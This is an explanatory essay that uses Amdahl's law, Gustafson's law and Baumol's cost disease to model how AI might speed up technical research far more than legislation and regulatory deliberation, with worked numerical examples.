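# Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease as models of uneven acceleration by AI

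## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up research but not deliberation?

Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease both model what happens to a whole when one part of it speeds up and another does not. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how much sooner a program finishes when faster hardware helps with only some of its work. Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, explains why a string quartet performance or a school lesson keeps getting more expensive compared with a radio or a shirt. Both models are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI may speed up some human activities enormously and barely affect others.

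Public deliberation here means whatever a society does to settle on a rule, such as hearings, drafting, bargaining, votes and treaty talks. If AI made technical research ten times as fast while deliberation kept its old pace, new technologies, some of them dangerous, would arrive much sooner, but laws about them would take as long to make as before.

### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring about a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. If the speed-up factor s is the number of times faster a step runs than before, a century of progress in a decade means s = 10 for technology as a whole.

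MacAskill and Moorhouse start their argument with the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends from early 2025. The hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. They then use an economic growth model in which returns diminish because the easy discoveries run out and people working in parallel get in one another's way. In that model, a century of progress in a decade requires roughly a 600-fold increase in total research effort. In their conservative scenario, which starts when AI matches human researchers, effort rises ten-million-fold.

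Thinking is only part of research, though. Drug trials in humans can't be hurried, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring another tenfold increase in effort, which still leaves them orders of magnitude to spare, and they consider a century's progress in a decade more likely than not. The tenfold allowance is a guess, and it is enough only if extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments, for instance through simulation or better experimental design. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven progress, with mathematics and computational biology well ahead of particle physics and drug development, and they point out that a stalled field need not stall the others, since overall progress is an average.

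By late 2026, people inside AI companies were making similar forecasts. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that forthcoming models could dramatically accelerate research in biology, weapons and economics, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) gives a second-hand report of something closer to a measurement. It says that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. That finding concerns AI research, so it is weak evidence about fields where researchers have to grow cells or wait for patients.

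To show what a tenfold speedup would do to politics, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. People land on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, lasts 31 hours. John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

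Compressing the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis into 31 hours is frightening only if Kennedy still thinks at normal speed. If everything had sped up tenfold, including his thinking and his advisers' arguments, 31 hours would have held as much deliberation as thirteen days did. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that under a perfectly uniform acceleration, the same events would happen faster and history would take the same course. They therefore offer a second thought experiment, in which technology keeps its historical pace but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day. Making people ten times slower is equivalent to making technology ten times faster, because only the ratio between their speeds matters.

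Suppose r technical developments per year call for a public decision, and each decision takes D years. Then r × D new developments arrive while a legislature works on one decision. If everything speeds up by a factor of s, developments arrive at a rate of s × r per year and each decision takes D/s years, so the number is still r × D. If only research speeds up, the number becomes s × r × D. For example, if a field produces three such developments a year and a legislature needs two years for each law, six developments arrive during the making of one law. If research alone becomes ten times faster, the number rises to sixty.

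The count is crude because it gives every development equal weight and doesn't account for a legislature dealing with several in a single act. It also doesn't measure how much worse decisions get when each one receives less time. Robert Kennedy's remark supports the idea that they get worse, but it is one participant's judgement, in hindsight, about one crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that deliberation would not speed up along with research because it depends on the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions. People need time to read, learn a subject, argue and change their minds. As an example of institutional delay, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to decide in late 2020 whether to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. The advisory committee met almost a month after the companies announced the results of the final trial,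 possibly because a rule requires the FDA to announce such meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. More computing power would not shorten that notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite terms of office, which normally last years, and treaties, which can take years to negotiate. Even an AI far more capable than any human would not necessarily speed up treaty negotiations by much.

A government can shorten a notice period by changing a rule, and may well do so in an emergency, but it cannot change how fast a committee member reads. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that very capable AI advisers might help decision-makers significantly, for example by forecasting the effects of a policy or finding a bargain that both sides can accept. But they doubt that this help would arrive on time everywhere. Officials may distrust or dislike such advice, and at the time of writing civil servants in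 sensitive parts of the US and British governments could not easily use the best models. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that AI does not speed up deliberation. The more careful claim is that it speeds up deliberation much less than research.

### The pacing problem

Long before language models, lawyers worried that legal institutions could not keep up with technological change, which they call the pacing problem. Larry Downes argued in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", and Thierer (2018) quotes this line with approval in *The Pacing Problem and the Future of Technology Regulation*. But the line compares things in different units, since the number of transistors on a chip can double without doubling the number of questions that a legislature has to answer.

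*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents more detailed evidence. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, documented rapid growth in computing power and in the reading and writing of DNA. He also argued that legislatures, agencies and courts were all taking longer to react than they had a few decades before. One of his examples is the US law on air pollution. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no provision for that standard to change, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically.

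A newer case comes from AI policy, where some current rules use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide which models need risk management. Developers have since learned to improve a model by spending more computing power while it answers, which the training figure does not include, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. According to the same report, the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

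The bioethicist Wendell Wallach remarked, "There has always been a pacing problem," but he worried that the pace had since increased sharply. The foreword to the volume by Marchant and colleagues traces the lag back to the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed machines in 1811. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that an explosion of technology would intensify the pacing problem tenfold, which matches the simple count above when s = 10 for research alone. Even if societies have always lived with this lag, those that could survive it at six developments per law may not be able to at sixty.

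The Collingridge dilemma makes it hard to solve this problem by legislating earlier. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that governments can steer a technology early on, but do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, the technology is so entrenched that it is hard to change. Faster research shortens the time between those two stages.

### Hazards, latency and the gap

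To get from "technology is fast and law is slow" to anything one could calculate, a few terms need fixed meanings.

A hazard is a capacity for large-scale harm, and it exists once somebody could use it, even if nobody does. A recipe for a more contagious virus becomes a hazard once a competent laboratory could follow it. Engineered pathogens are the leading example because faster research could make them easier to develop. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to make gene synthesis cheaper and more flexible, and to reduce the expertise and resources needed to make a bioweapon. Their list of destructive technologies also includes swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals.

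The length of a human-bound step, such as the FDA's 15 days of notice, depends on human attention, negotiation or a fixed calendar, and more analysis does not shorten it. Checking the statistics in a vaccine application is not human-bound, at least in principle, because better software could do more of it in less time.

Latency is the time one case takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of cases completed per year. If the FDA set up a second vaccine committee, it could hear twice as many applications a year, which would double its throughput. Latency would stay the same because each application would still have to wait the 15 days. AI that lets an agency's staff handle more files may greatly increase throughput, but the response to a single new pathogen depends on the latency of the one rule that addresses it.

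The hazard–governance gap is the time between the moment a hazard exists and the moment a rule that addresses it is in force:

gap = (date the rule takes effect) − (date the hazard exists)

The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in March 1970, so the gap between the first explosion and this rule was nearly 25 years. If the treaty had taken effect in July 1944, the gap would have been minus one year, because the rule would have come first.

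Part of a regulatory delay can pass before anyone in government knows there is something to regulate. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots that run on general-purpose AI, therefore proposes measuring separately how late reports reach the authorities and how long institutions then take to respond. The distinction is useful beyond robots, since AI might shorten the wait for a report without shortening the negotiation that follows. Direct evidence on such robots in use is still limited, according to the paper, so its measures have not yet been tested.

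### Why borrow from computing and economics?

The literature on the pacing problem establishes that one side moves faster than the other, but not how much sooner a new vaccine would arrive if research ran ten times as fast and approval did not, or how much approval would then cost relative to everything else. Amdahl's law provides a formula for the time saved, in which the share of the work that stays slow limits the overall speed-up, however fast the rest becomes. Under Baumol's cost disease, an activity that never gets more productive becomes more expensive relative to those that do.

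Both answers depend on the slow and fast parts belonging to the same process. Vaccine research and regulatory approval do, because a company may not sell a vaccine until a regulator has approved it. A group that engineers a pathogen in secret does not seek approval, so approval is not a step in its process and a slow regulator does not delay it.

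## What does Amdahl's law say about a step that cannot be sped up?

Amdahl's law began as an argument about which kind of computer to build. By the 1960s some designers thought a single processor was close to its limits and that real progress would come from many processors working on one problem. Daniel Slotnick was developing such a machine, the ILLIAC IV, which was to have 256 processors that all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, debated him at a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967.

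Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in ordinary production work went on "housekeeping", meaning the management of data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not divide it among themselves. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Between a seventh and a fifth of the work would therefore remain sequential, and a parallel machine could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one, however many processors it had. He also expected irregularities in real physical problems, such as uneven boundaries and materials, to slow a parallel machine by another factor of roughly three to ten. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved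 by nearly as much.

HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015) reports that, in the debate, Amdahl estimated that the operating system of a machine like the ILLIAC IV would take up 25 to 45% of its processing. A version with 64 processors would then run only two to four times as fast as one processor. The printed article contains no equations, but Amdahl showed a formula on his slides. Three years later, Willis Ware repeated it in a report for the RAND Corporation and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl (2013) returned to this original formula in an autobiographical article.

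HPCwire also reports that Amdahl was not against parallel computing, and that he never meant his argument to cover machines whose processors have separate memories and follow separate instructions. Parliaments are much further from what he meant it to cover, so whether it applies to them depends more on its assumptions than on his authority.

### The derivation

Suppose a process takes a time T. A share p of that time goes on work that a new tool makes s times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − p, goes on work that the tool does not affect. The textbook *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025) derives the law by writing the original time as the sum of these two parts:

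old time = (1 − p) × T + p × T

The tool divides only the second part by s:

new time = (1 − p) × T + (p × T)/s

The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new time. T cancels, which leaves Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the total speed-up approaches a ceiling that it never passes:

ceiling = 1 / (1 − p)

Amdahl's figures fit the formula. With 64 processors, it gives a speed-up of 3.8 if 25% of the work is sequential and 2.2 if 45% is. Both fall within the range of two to four that Amdahl gave Slotnick.

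*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, engineers get an accepted design only 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.25. Wang warns that the 20% is an illustration, not an estimate of how engineers spend their time. If AI also helps with checking and debugging, p is larger and so is the maximum speedup.

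For a process with several steps, each with its own share of the original time and its own speed-up factor, the formula becomes:

total speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

The shares add up to 1, and a step that stays as slow as before has s = 1.

A slow step also takes up a growing part of the shortened process:

slow step's share of the new time = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When the rest of a process speeds up, an unchanged step's new share of the total time equals its old share multiplied by the overall speed-up. If the whole process runs twice as fast, the step's share doubles, although the step itself takes as long as before.

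### Six years of research, then four of legislation

In a hypothetical example, researchers need six years to develop a technology, and a parliament then needs four years to pass the law required to sell it. Research takes 60% of the ten years, so p = 0.6.

| Speed-up factor for research (s) | Research, years | Legislation, years | Total, years | Total speed-up | Legislation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
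| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.46 | 98.5% |
| no limit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes early. Doubling the speed of research saves three years, and going from twice to ten times the old speed saves another 2.4 years. The next tenfold improvement, from s = 10 to s = 100, saves about six and a half months. Any further speedup saves three weeks at most.

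The step most worth speeding up therefore changes. Before AI, doubling the speed of research saves three years and doubling the speed of legislation saves two. Once research runs ten times faster, doubling its speed again saves less than four months, while doubling the speed of legislation still saves two years. Amdahl similarly advised computer designers to improve sequential processing along with parallel processing.

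The whole process can be sped up by more than the ceiling of 2.5 if parliament speeds up even part of its work. Suppose parliament spends one of its four years on drafting and analysis and three on negotiation, and AI makes research ten times faster and drafting and analysis five times faster. The process then takes 0.6 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.8 years instead of ten, which is about 2.6 times faster. The ceiling rises to 10/3, or about 3.3, because only the three years of negotiation are not sped up.

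Research also has slow parts, which makes the bottom rows of the table doubtful. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people do with AI, treating human judgement on novel questions as the part that stays slow. If roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on the last, research can get at most about ten times faster. Liang uses this split to explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years rather than months. But the 90% is an assumption, and it yields only the slower end of Amodei's range. A century in five years needs a twentyfold speed-up, so the slow part could be no more than 5%. In the six-plus-four-year example, if a tenth of the research could not be sped up, 0.6 years of it would remain even if AI did the rest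 instantly, and the total could not fall below 4.6 years.

Liang points out that the chain of insights is slow only in that adding AI researchers does not shorten it. An AI that thought a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year of it in a few days. Similarly, a faster processor would speed up Amdahl's housekeeping, but more processors would not. Neither more AIs nor faster ones would shorten a human-bound step such as the FDA's notice period.

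### Assumptions and overlap

The derivation of Amdahl's law requires the total amount of work to stay the same. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, calls this an often neglected condition and shows how easily a program can violate it. A crude sorting method needs up to about a million comparisons to sort 1,000 names, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. If ten processors sort 100 names each, each needs about 10,000 comparisons, and merging the ten lists takes at most another 9,000. The total falls to 109,000, so ten processors can finish the job far more than ten times sooner. Most of that gain comes from splitting up the list, which a single processor could also have done. Similarly, a parliament that copied another country's statute would finish sooner than the formula predicts because it had less work to do, even if it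 did nothing faster.

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between serial and parallel work among the law's assumptions, and argues that this assumption no longer holds for modern computers. The division may not stay fixed for long in politics either. If AI learns to do part of what committee staff do now, that part moves from 1 − p to p, and the ceiling rises. A ceiling calculated from today's division of labour is therefore a poor guide to what will be possible in ten years. The formula also doesn't allow fast work to replace slow work.

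Amdahl's law assumes that the length of the slow step does not depend on the speed of the fast one. In the example, legislation takes four years whether research took six years or seven months. But legislators might need longer if ten times faster research produced a technology that nobody had had time to get used to. If legislation took six years, the total at s = 10 would be 6.6 years and the speed-up only 1.5. If it took 9.4 years, faster research would save no time overall. Faster research could also shorten legislation, if better evidence settled disputes sooner. If legislation took three years, the total would be 3.6 years and the speed-up 2.8, which is above the law's ceiling of 2.5.

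The formula also assumes that the steps do not overlap, so parliament starts only when research is complete. Real parliaments sometimes start earlier. If this one starts when research is half done, legislation at the old pace begins in year 3 and ends in year 7, a year after the research. With research ten times faster, the halfway point comes after 0.3 years and the law is ready after 4.3. AI has then made the process 1.6 times faster, compared with 2.2 times without overlap.

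If both steps start on the same day, the total is the time the longer step takes. It falls from six years, the time research used to take, to four years, the time legislation takes. Research only has to run 1.5 times faster to achieve this speed-up of 1.5, and accelerating it further does not shorten the total.

Overlap brings the finish forward at either pace of research, but it reduces the time AI saves. AI saves 5.4 years with no overlap, 2.7 when parliament starts halfway through the research, and two when both start together. These figures assume that legislation still takes four years when parliament cannot yet see the finished technology. The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to doubt that, since a parliament that starts early knows less about what it is regulating and may have to start again.

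When steps overlap, the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. Wang notes that a faster tool may save no time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review. A scientific report that arrives in June instead of September does not help a law pass sooner if parliament next sits in October.

### Gustafson's reply

For two decades, people used Amdahl's argument as a reason not to build machines with very many processors. Then researchers at Sandia National Laboratories got results that seemed to contradict it. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three programs that calculated the stresses in a beam, the movement of surface waves and the flow of an unstable fluid. The serial part took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time, and for those shares Amdahl's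 formula gives a speed-up of about 110 to 200.

Gustafson's explanation was that Amdahl had kept the size of the problem fixed. Outside academic research, he argued, hardly anyone runs the same problem on larger and larger machines to see how soon it finishes. People with a faster computer choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the program again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. It is therefore more realistic to fix the running time and ask how much more work fits into it. To a first approximation, the serial parts, such as loading the program, do not grow with the problem.

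Let q be the share of the time on the fast machine that goes on the slow part. In that time, the fast part gets through s times as much work as it would have done on the slow machine. Gustafson, who credits the idea to his colleague E. Barsis, arrives at:

scaled speed-up = q + (1 − q) × s

In his case s is the number of processors. The result has no ceiling, because it rises in a straight line as s grows.

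Shi showed that the two formulas are mathematically the same and only seemed to contradict each other because they measure the slow step's share of the time at different moments. Amdahl's 1 − p is its share before the speed-up, and Gustafson's q is its share afterwards. In the six-plus-four-year example at s = 10, legislation takes 40% of the time before and 87% after. Amdahl's formula with 40% and Gustafson's with 87% (0.87 + 0.13 × 10) both give a speed-up of 2.2. Someone who mistakenly put 87% into Amdahl's formula would get 1.13 and conclude that AI had hardly helped. When Shi converted Gustafson's serial shares to Amdahl's definition, they fell to less than a thousandth of a per cent, and with shares that small Amdahl's formula also gives speed-ups above 1,000.

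Shi is right about the algebra, but that doesn't refute Gustafson's observation about what people do with a faster machine, which is a claim about behaviour. Researchers who work ten times faster could finish six years of planned work in about seven months, but they may not stop there. If they continue for the full six years, they do work that would once have taken sixty. With the four years of legislation that follow, the decade then contains 64 years of work at the old pace, and the scaled speed-up is 0.4 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4.

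The figure of 6.4 assumes that legislation still takes four years in total. A fixed time makes sense for loading a program, which happens only once however fine the grid, but sixty years' worth of research may well produce ten technologies where six years' worth produced one. If each technology needs its own law and parliament deals with them one at a time, the legislation takes 40 years and the whole programme takes 46, instead of the 100 it would have taken at the old pace. The speed-up is again 2.2, as in Amdahl's version, because the slow work has grown as much as the fast work.

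More research does not necessarily give a parliament more to legislate on. Gustafson's users mostly studied the same beam or fluid in more detail, and ten times as much research on one drug may improve understanding of that drug without producing new ones. A single act could also cover ten related technologies, which would make legislation more like loading a program, a step that does not take longer when the problem is larger. A parliament with enough committees could also pass more laws in the same time by working on ten at once.

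The two formulas therefore describe different uses of faster research. In Amdahl's version, people make the same discovery sooner, and one law becomes the bottleneck for one technology, while in Gustafson's they make more discoveries in the same time. The count in which six new developments per law became sixty applies to the second case, in which researchers turn all their extra speed into new developments. Wang describes a similar effect in chip design, where an AI can produce more candidates than engineers can inspect, so the number of candidates rises while the number of accepted changes falls. If matters reached a parliament faster than it could deal with them, a backlog would form, and a new matter would have to wait before its own four years began.

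## What does Baumol's cost disease say, and how does it differ from Amdahl's law?

William Baumol arrived at the cost disease by asking why theatres and orchestras kept running short of money. He studied the question with William Bowen, a fellow economist at Princeton, in *Performing Arts* (1966). Output per hour of work across the American economy had risen by about 2% a year for half a century, but live performance left little room for saving labour. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes their best-known example, a Schubert quartet that lasts 45 minutes. The four musicians put in three hours of work between them, and nobody has found a way to perform the piece with much less.

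The musicians' pay cannot stay where it was in Schubert's day, though, because people who could earn far more in a factory or an office would stop becoming violinists. So orchestras have to raise pay roughly in line with the rest of the economy. An hour of playing yields no more music than before, so the whole raise adds to the cost of the concert. Relative to goods whose makers become 2% more productive every year, the cost of a concert doubles in about 35 years.

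### The two-sector model

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) extended the argument from concerts to the whole economy. Its subtitle, *The Anatomy of Urban Crisis*, refers to large American cities, where reforming mayors could not find enough waste to explain the deficits.

Baumol divides the economy into two kinds of activity. In progressive activities, such as manufacturing, new methods and machines raise output per hour year after year. In stagnant ones, which he originally called "nonprogressive", productivity rises only occasionally. He attributes the difference to the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. But parents care how many pupils share a teacher, because the teacher's time is a large part of what they want. Baumol calls the distinction a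 matter of degree, because stagnant activities also see some gains. For example, a jet saves a travelling lecturer many hours, and recordings let huge audiences hear a single performance.

In the model, L₁ people work in the stagnant sector and L₂ in the progressive one. The constants a and b are what one worker produces in each sector at the start, and s is the speed-up factor, here the number of times more a progressive worker produces than at the start:

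stagnant output = a × L₁

progressive output = b × L₂ × s

Baumol lets s grow at a steady rate r, so that s = e^(rt) after t years. He ignores all costs except wages, which he admits is unrealistic. Both sectors pay the same wage w, because a sector that paid less for long would lose its workers. The cost of one unit is then w/a in the stagnant sector and w/(b × s) in the progressive one. Dividing the first by the second gives:

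relative cost of stagnant output = (b/a) × s

If factories become ten times more productive and schools do not, a lesson costs ten times as much relative to a radio as it did before. This holds whatever happens to the general level of wages, because the wage cancels out of the ratio of the two prices.

The result depends on how people respond to the price. If they keep spending the same share of their money on each kind of output, nobody has to change jobs. Stagnant output stays constant while progressive output grows, so concerts become a shrinking part of what the economy produces. If people cut their spending on stagnant output, that output falls. Baumol thought this had already happened to made-to-measure clothes, fine handmade furniture and stately homes, and that restaurants serving haute cuisine might be next.

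People may instead insist on having more lessons as they get more radios, or a government may pay for the extra lessons. Workers then have to move into the stagnant sector. Baumol put higher education in this category, along with most city services, including schools, police, hospitals and inspections. He argued that city budgets would keep growing even under perfect management, a trend "for which no man and no group should be blamed".

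### How the model becomes Amdahl's law

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Fifty give lessons and fifty make radios, and each worker produces one lesson or one radio a day. People want exactly one lesson for every radio. Radio makers then become more productive.

| Productivity of radio makers (s) | Years to get there at 2% a year | Share of workers giving lessons | Lessons and radios per day, each | Growth of total output per year |
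|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 1% |
| 2 | 35 | 67% | 67 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 115 | 91% | 91 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 230 | 99% | 99 | 0.02% |

At s = 10, 91 people teach and nine make radios, and the economy produces about 1.8 times as many lessons and radios as at the start. Amdahl's formula with p = 0.5 and s = 10 gives the same answer, 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82. A lesson and a radio together used to take two worker-days and now take 1.1. Output can't more than double, because each lesson still takes a full worker-day.

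The match is exact for any starting point. If K is the number of stagnant workers per progressive worker at the start, Baumol's equations give:

stagnant share of workers = K × s / (1 + K × s)

Amdahl's 1 − p is the stagnant share of the work before the speed-up, which equals K/(1 + K). Substituting this into the formula for the slow step's share of the new time gives the same expression. Total output grows at a rate of r/(1 + K × s), which falls towards zero as s rises. Baumol's article came out two months after Amdahl's talk and does not mention it.

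However, the two models reach this result differently. In Amdahl's law, a computer that finishes its parallel work sooner stops sooner. In Baumol's economy, 41 radio makers have to become teachers. If they can't, the economy still produces only 50 lessons a day, and the extra radios have no lessons to go with them. Laboratory staff who are no longer needed can't become legislators in the same way, because the law usually fixes the number of seats.

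### Computing in the 1970s

Many activities combine a progressive part with a stagnant one. *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) calls an activity asymptotically stagnant if it uses the two in roughly fixed proportions. Such an activity gets cheaper quickly while the progressive part makes up most of its cost. Eventually the stagnant part makes up nearly all of the cost, and the whole activity behaves like a stagnant one.

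Computing was a surprising example of the cost disease. Baumol, in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, cites estimates that the share of computing budgets spent on handicraft work, mainly writing software, rose from perhaps 20% at the start of the 1970s to some 80% at the end. Spending on hardware therefore went from four times spending on that work to a quarter of it. If customers used the same amount of programming per machine throughout, the price of hardware relative to programmers' work fell by a factor of sixteen, or by less if they came to use more.

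A $100 computing budget might consist of $80 for hardware and $20 for software. If hardware becomes sixteen times cheaper, the total falls by three quarters, to $25. If hardware becomes sixteen times cheaper again, the total falls only to about $20.30, and software makes up more than 98% of it. From then on, the cost of computing follows programmers' pay, which rises with wages elsewhere.

Baumol counted "certain types of research" among the activities with an essential handicraft component, alongside teaching and software. He thought this slowed growth, because research makes factories more productive, which raises wages and makes research more expensive relative to goods. Firms then buy less research, and productivity grows more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast AI that can stand in for researchers, which would instead make research a progressive activity and stop its rising relative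 cost from slowing growth.

Baumol's own 1967 test helps explain such a reversal. It asks whether people value the labour itself or only what it produces. Much research belongs with the air conditioner, because a patient who takes a new drug doesn't care how many hours of thought went into it. Researchers' labour was hard to replace, but few people valued it for its own sake. Parts of public deliberation are closer to the quartet. Voters may want their representatives to hear the arguments and decide for themselves, and producing the same legal text faster would not give them that. Drafting a clause, however, is mostly a means to an end. Baumol's claim that an activity's technology determines its class therefore needs a qualification, because a new technology can move part of an activity from one class to the other.

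### Prices and output in American industries

William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. He checked whether prices rose faster and output grew more slowly in industries with slower productivity growth.

The price prediction held almost exactly. When an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly than another's, its prices rose about one percentage point a year faster. Nordhaus also found that stagnant industries' real output, which is output adjusted for price changes, grew more slowly. Each percentage point of extra productivity growth went with about three quarters of a point of extra growth in real output. The shift of activity towards stagnant industries had also lowered overall productivity growth, as Baumol predicted.

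Errors in the statistics could produce some of this pattern. Statisticians often calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If hospitals get better at curing people and the index misses the improvement, measured prices grow too fast and measured productivity grows too slowly by the same amount, which looks just like the cost disease. But *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) reports that studies limited to industries with easily measured output, including Nordhaus's, have not refuted the predictions either.

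Nordhaus's result on output is evidence against strictly fixed proportions, under which stagnant and progressive output would have grown at the same rate. If his three-quarters relationship held for a tenfold gain, the stagnant sector's share of workers would rise from half to about 64%, rather than the 91% implied by fixed proportions, though this extrapolates a long way from an average over industries. Baumol's figures for broad sectors are closer to fixed proportions. He found that students taught, concerts attended and rubbish collected had fallen only slightly relative to watches, shoes and shovels. Nordhaus may have found larger shifts in output because he compared individual industries, and coal can replace oil more easily than shoes can replace schooling.

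The cost disease does not explain every increase in the cost of services. Robert Archibald and David Feldman argued in 2006 that it was the main cause of rising costs at American universities, but Robert Martin and Carter Hill estimated in 2014 that it accounted for only 23 to 32% of the increase. A regulator's budget may keep growing because of the cost disease, bad management, or both.

### Services that other industries use

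Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, worked out an important exception to Baumol's prediction of slowing growth. It concerns stagnant services that firms use to make something else, rather than those people buy for themselves.

In one of the two economies Oulton compares, people buy cars and haircuts. Overall productivity growth is the average of growth in the two industries, weighted by each industry's share of workers. If productivity grows 3% a year in cars and 1% in haircuts, overall growth is 2.6% when a fifth of workers cut hair and 2% when half do.

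In the other economy, people buy only cars, and car makers use business services such as accounting and advertising. Productivity growth in services now adds to growth in car making:

overall growth = growth in cars + (share of workers in services) × (growth in services)

With the same rates of 3% and 1%, growth is 3.2% when a fifth of workers are in services and 3.5% when half are. Moving workers into the slower industry raises overall growth because more of them then work where a second source of improvement applies. This requires productivity in services to rise at least a little. Firms must also be able to replace their own workers with bought-in services easily enough that the services industry employs more people as services get cheaper relative to labour.

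Oulton calculated that the United Kingdom's shift towards financial and business services had added about 0.08 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which was 0.94% from 1973 to 1995. The effect is small, but Baumol's model would have predicted a loss. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* accepts Oulton's logic but reports that Jochen Hartwig and Hagen Krämer (2019) found falling productivity in business services in six large economies. If productivity really fell, moving workers into business services reduced growth. Oulton suspects measurement errors, and the dispute remains open because the output of an advertising agency or a law firm is hard to measure.

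Oulton's exception gives little reason to expect faster regulatory approvals, even though they are inputs that nobody buys for their own sake. In Oulton's model, better methods in the car industry save on both inputs, so each car needs fewer hours of factory work and fewer hours of accounting. A vaccine company that does better research still needs one approval for each vaccine, and it can't replace the approval with more of its own staff, as a car maker can replace an outside accountant. Amdahl's law is the better guide in such cases.

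### What money can buy

Amdahl's law measures how long somebody waits for a result, while Baumol's original model does not include waiting time. A quartet's 45-minute performance enters that model only as three hours of labour and the cost of those hours. The two give the same shares when outputs stay in fixed proportion, but a 91% share of the labour in Baumol's economy needs a different remedy from a 91% share of the running time in Amdahl's computer.

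Baumol came to insist that a society can afford the high cost of services such as lessons, so the remedy is to pay it. In the economy of 100 workers, lessons take up 91% of spending once radio makers are ten times more productive, yet people have 91 lessons a day instead of 50, and 91 radios as well. Lessons have become more expensive relative to radios but not relative to wages, because one lesson still takes one day of somebody's work and the buyer earns the same wage as the teacher.

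Haydn's "Emperor" quartet shows this over a longer period. It still takes four musicians 25 to 30 minutes to play, according to the NZ Herald, so a performance takes up to two hours of musicians' work, as it did in his time. Material living standards in Western Europe have grown at least twentyfold since then. If listeners' wages have kept pace with musicians', listeners can afford as many concerts as their ancestors could and twenty times as much of most other things.

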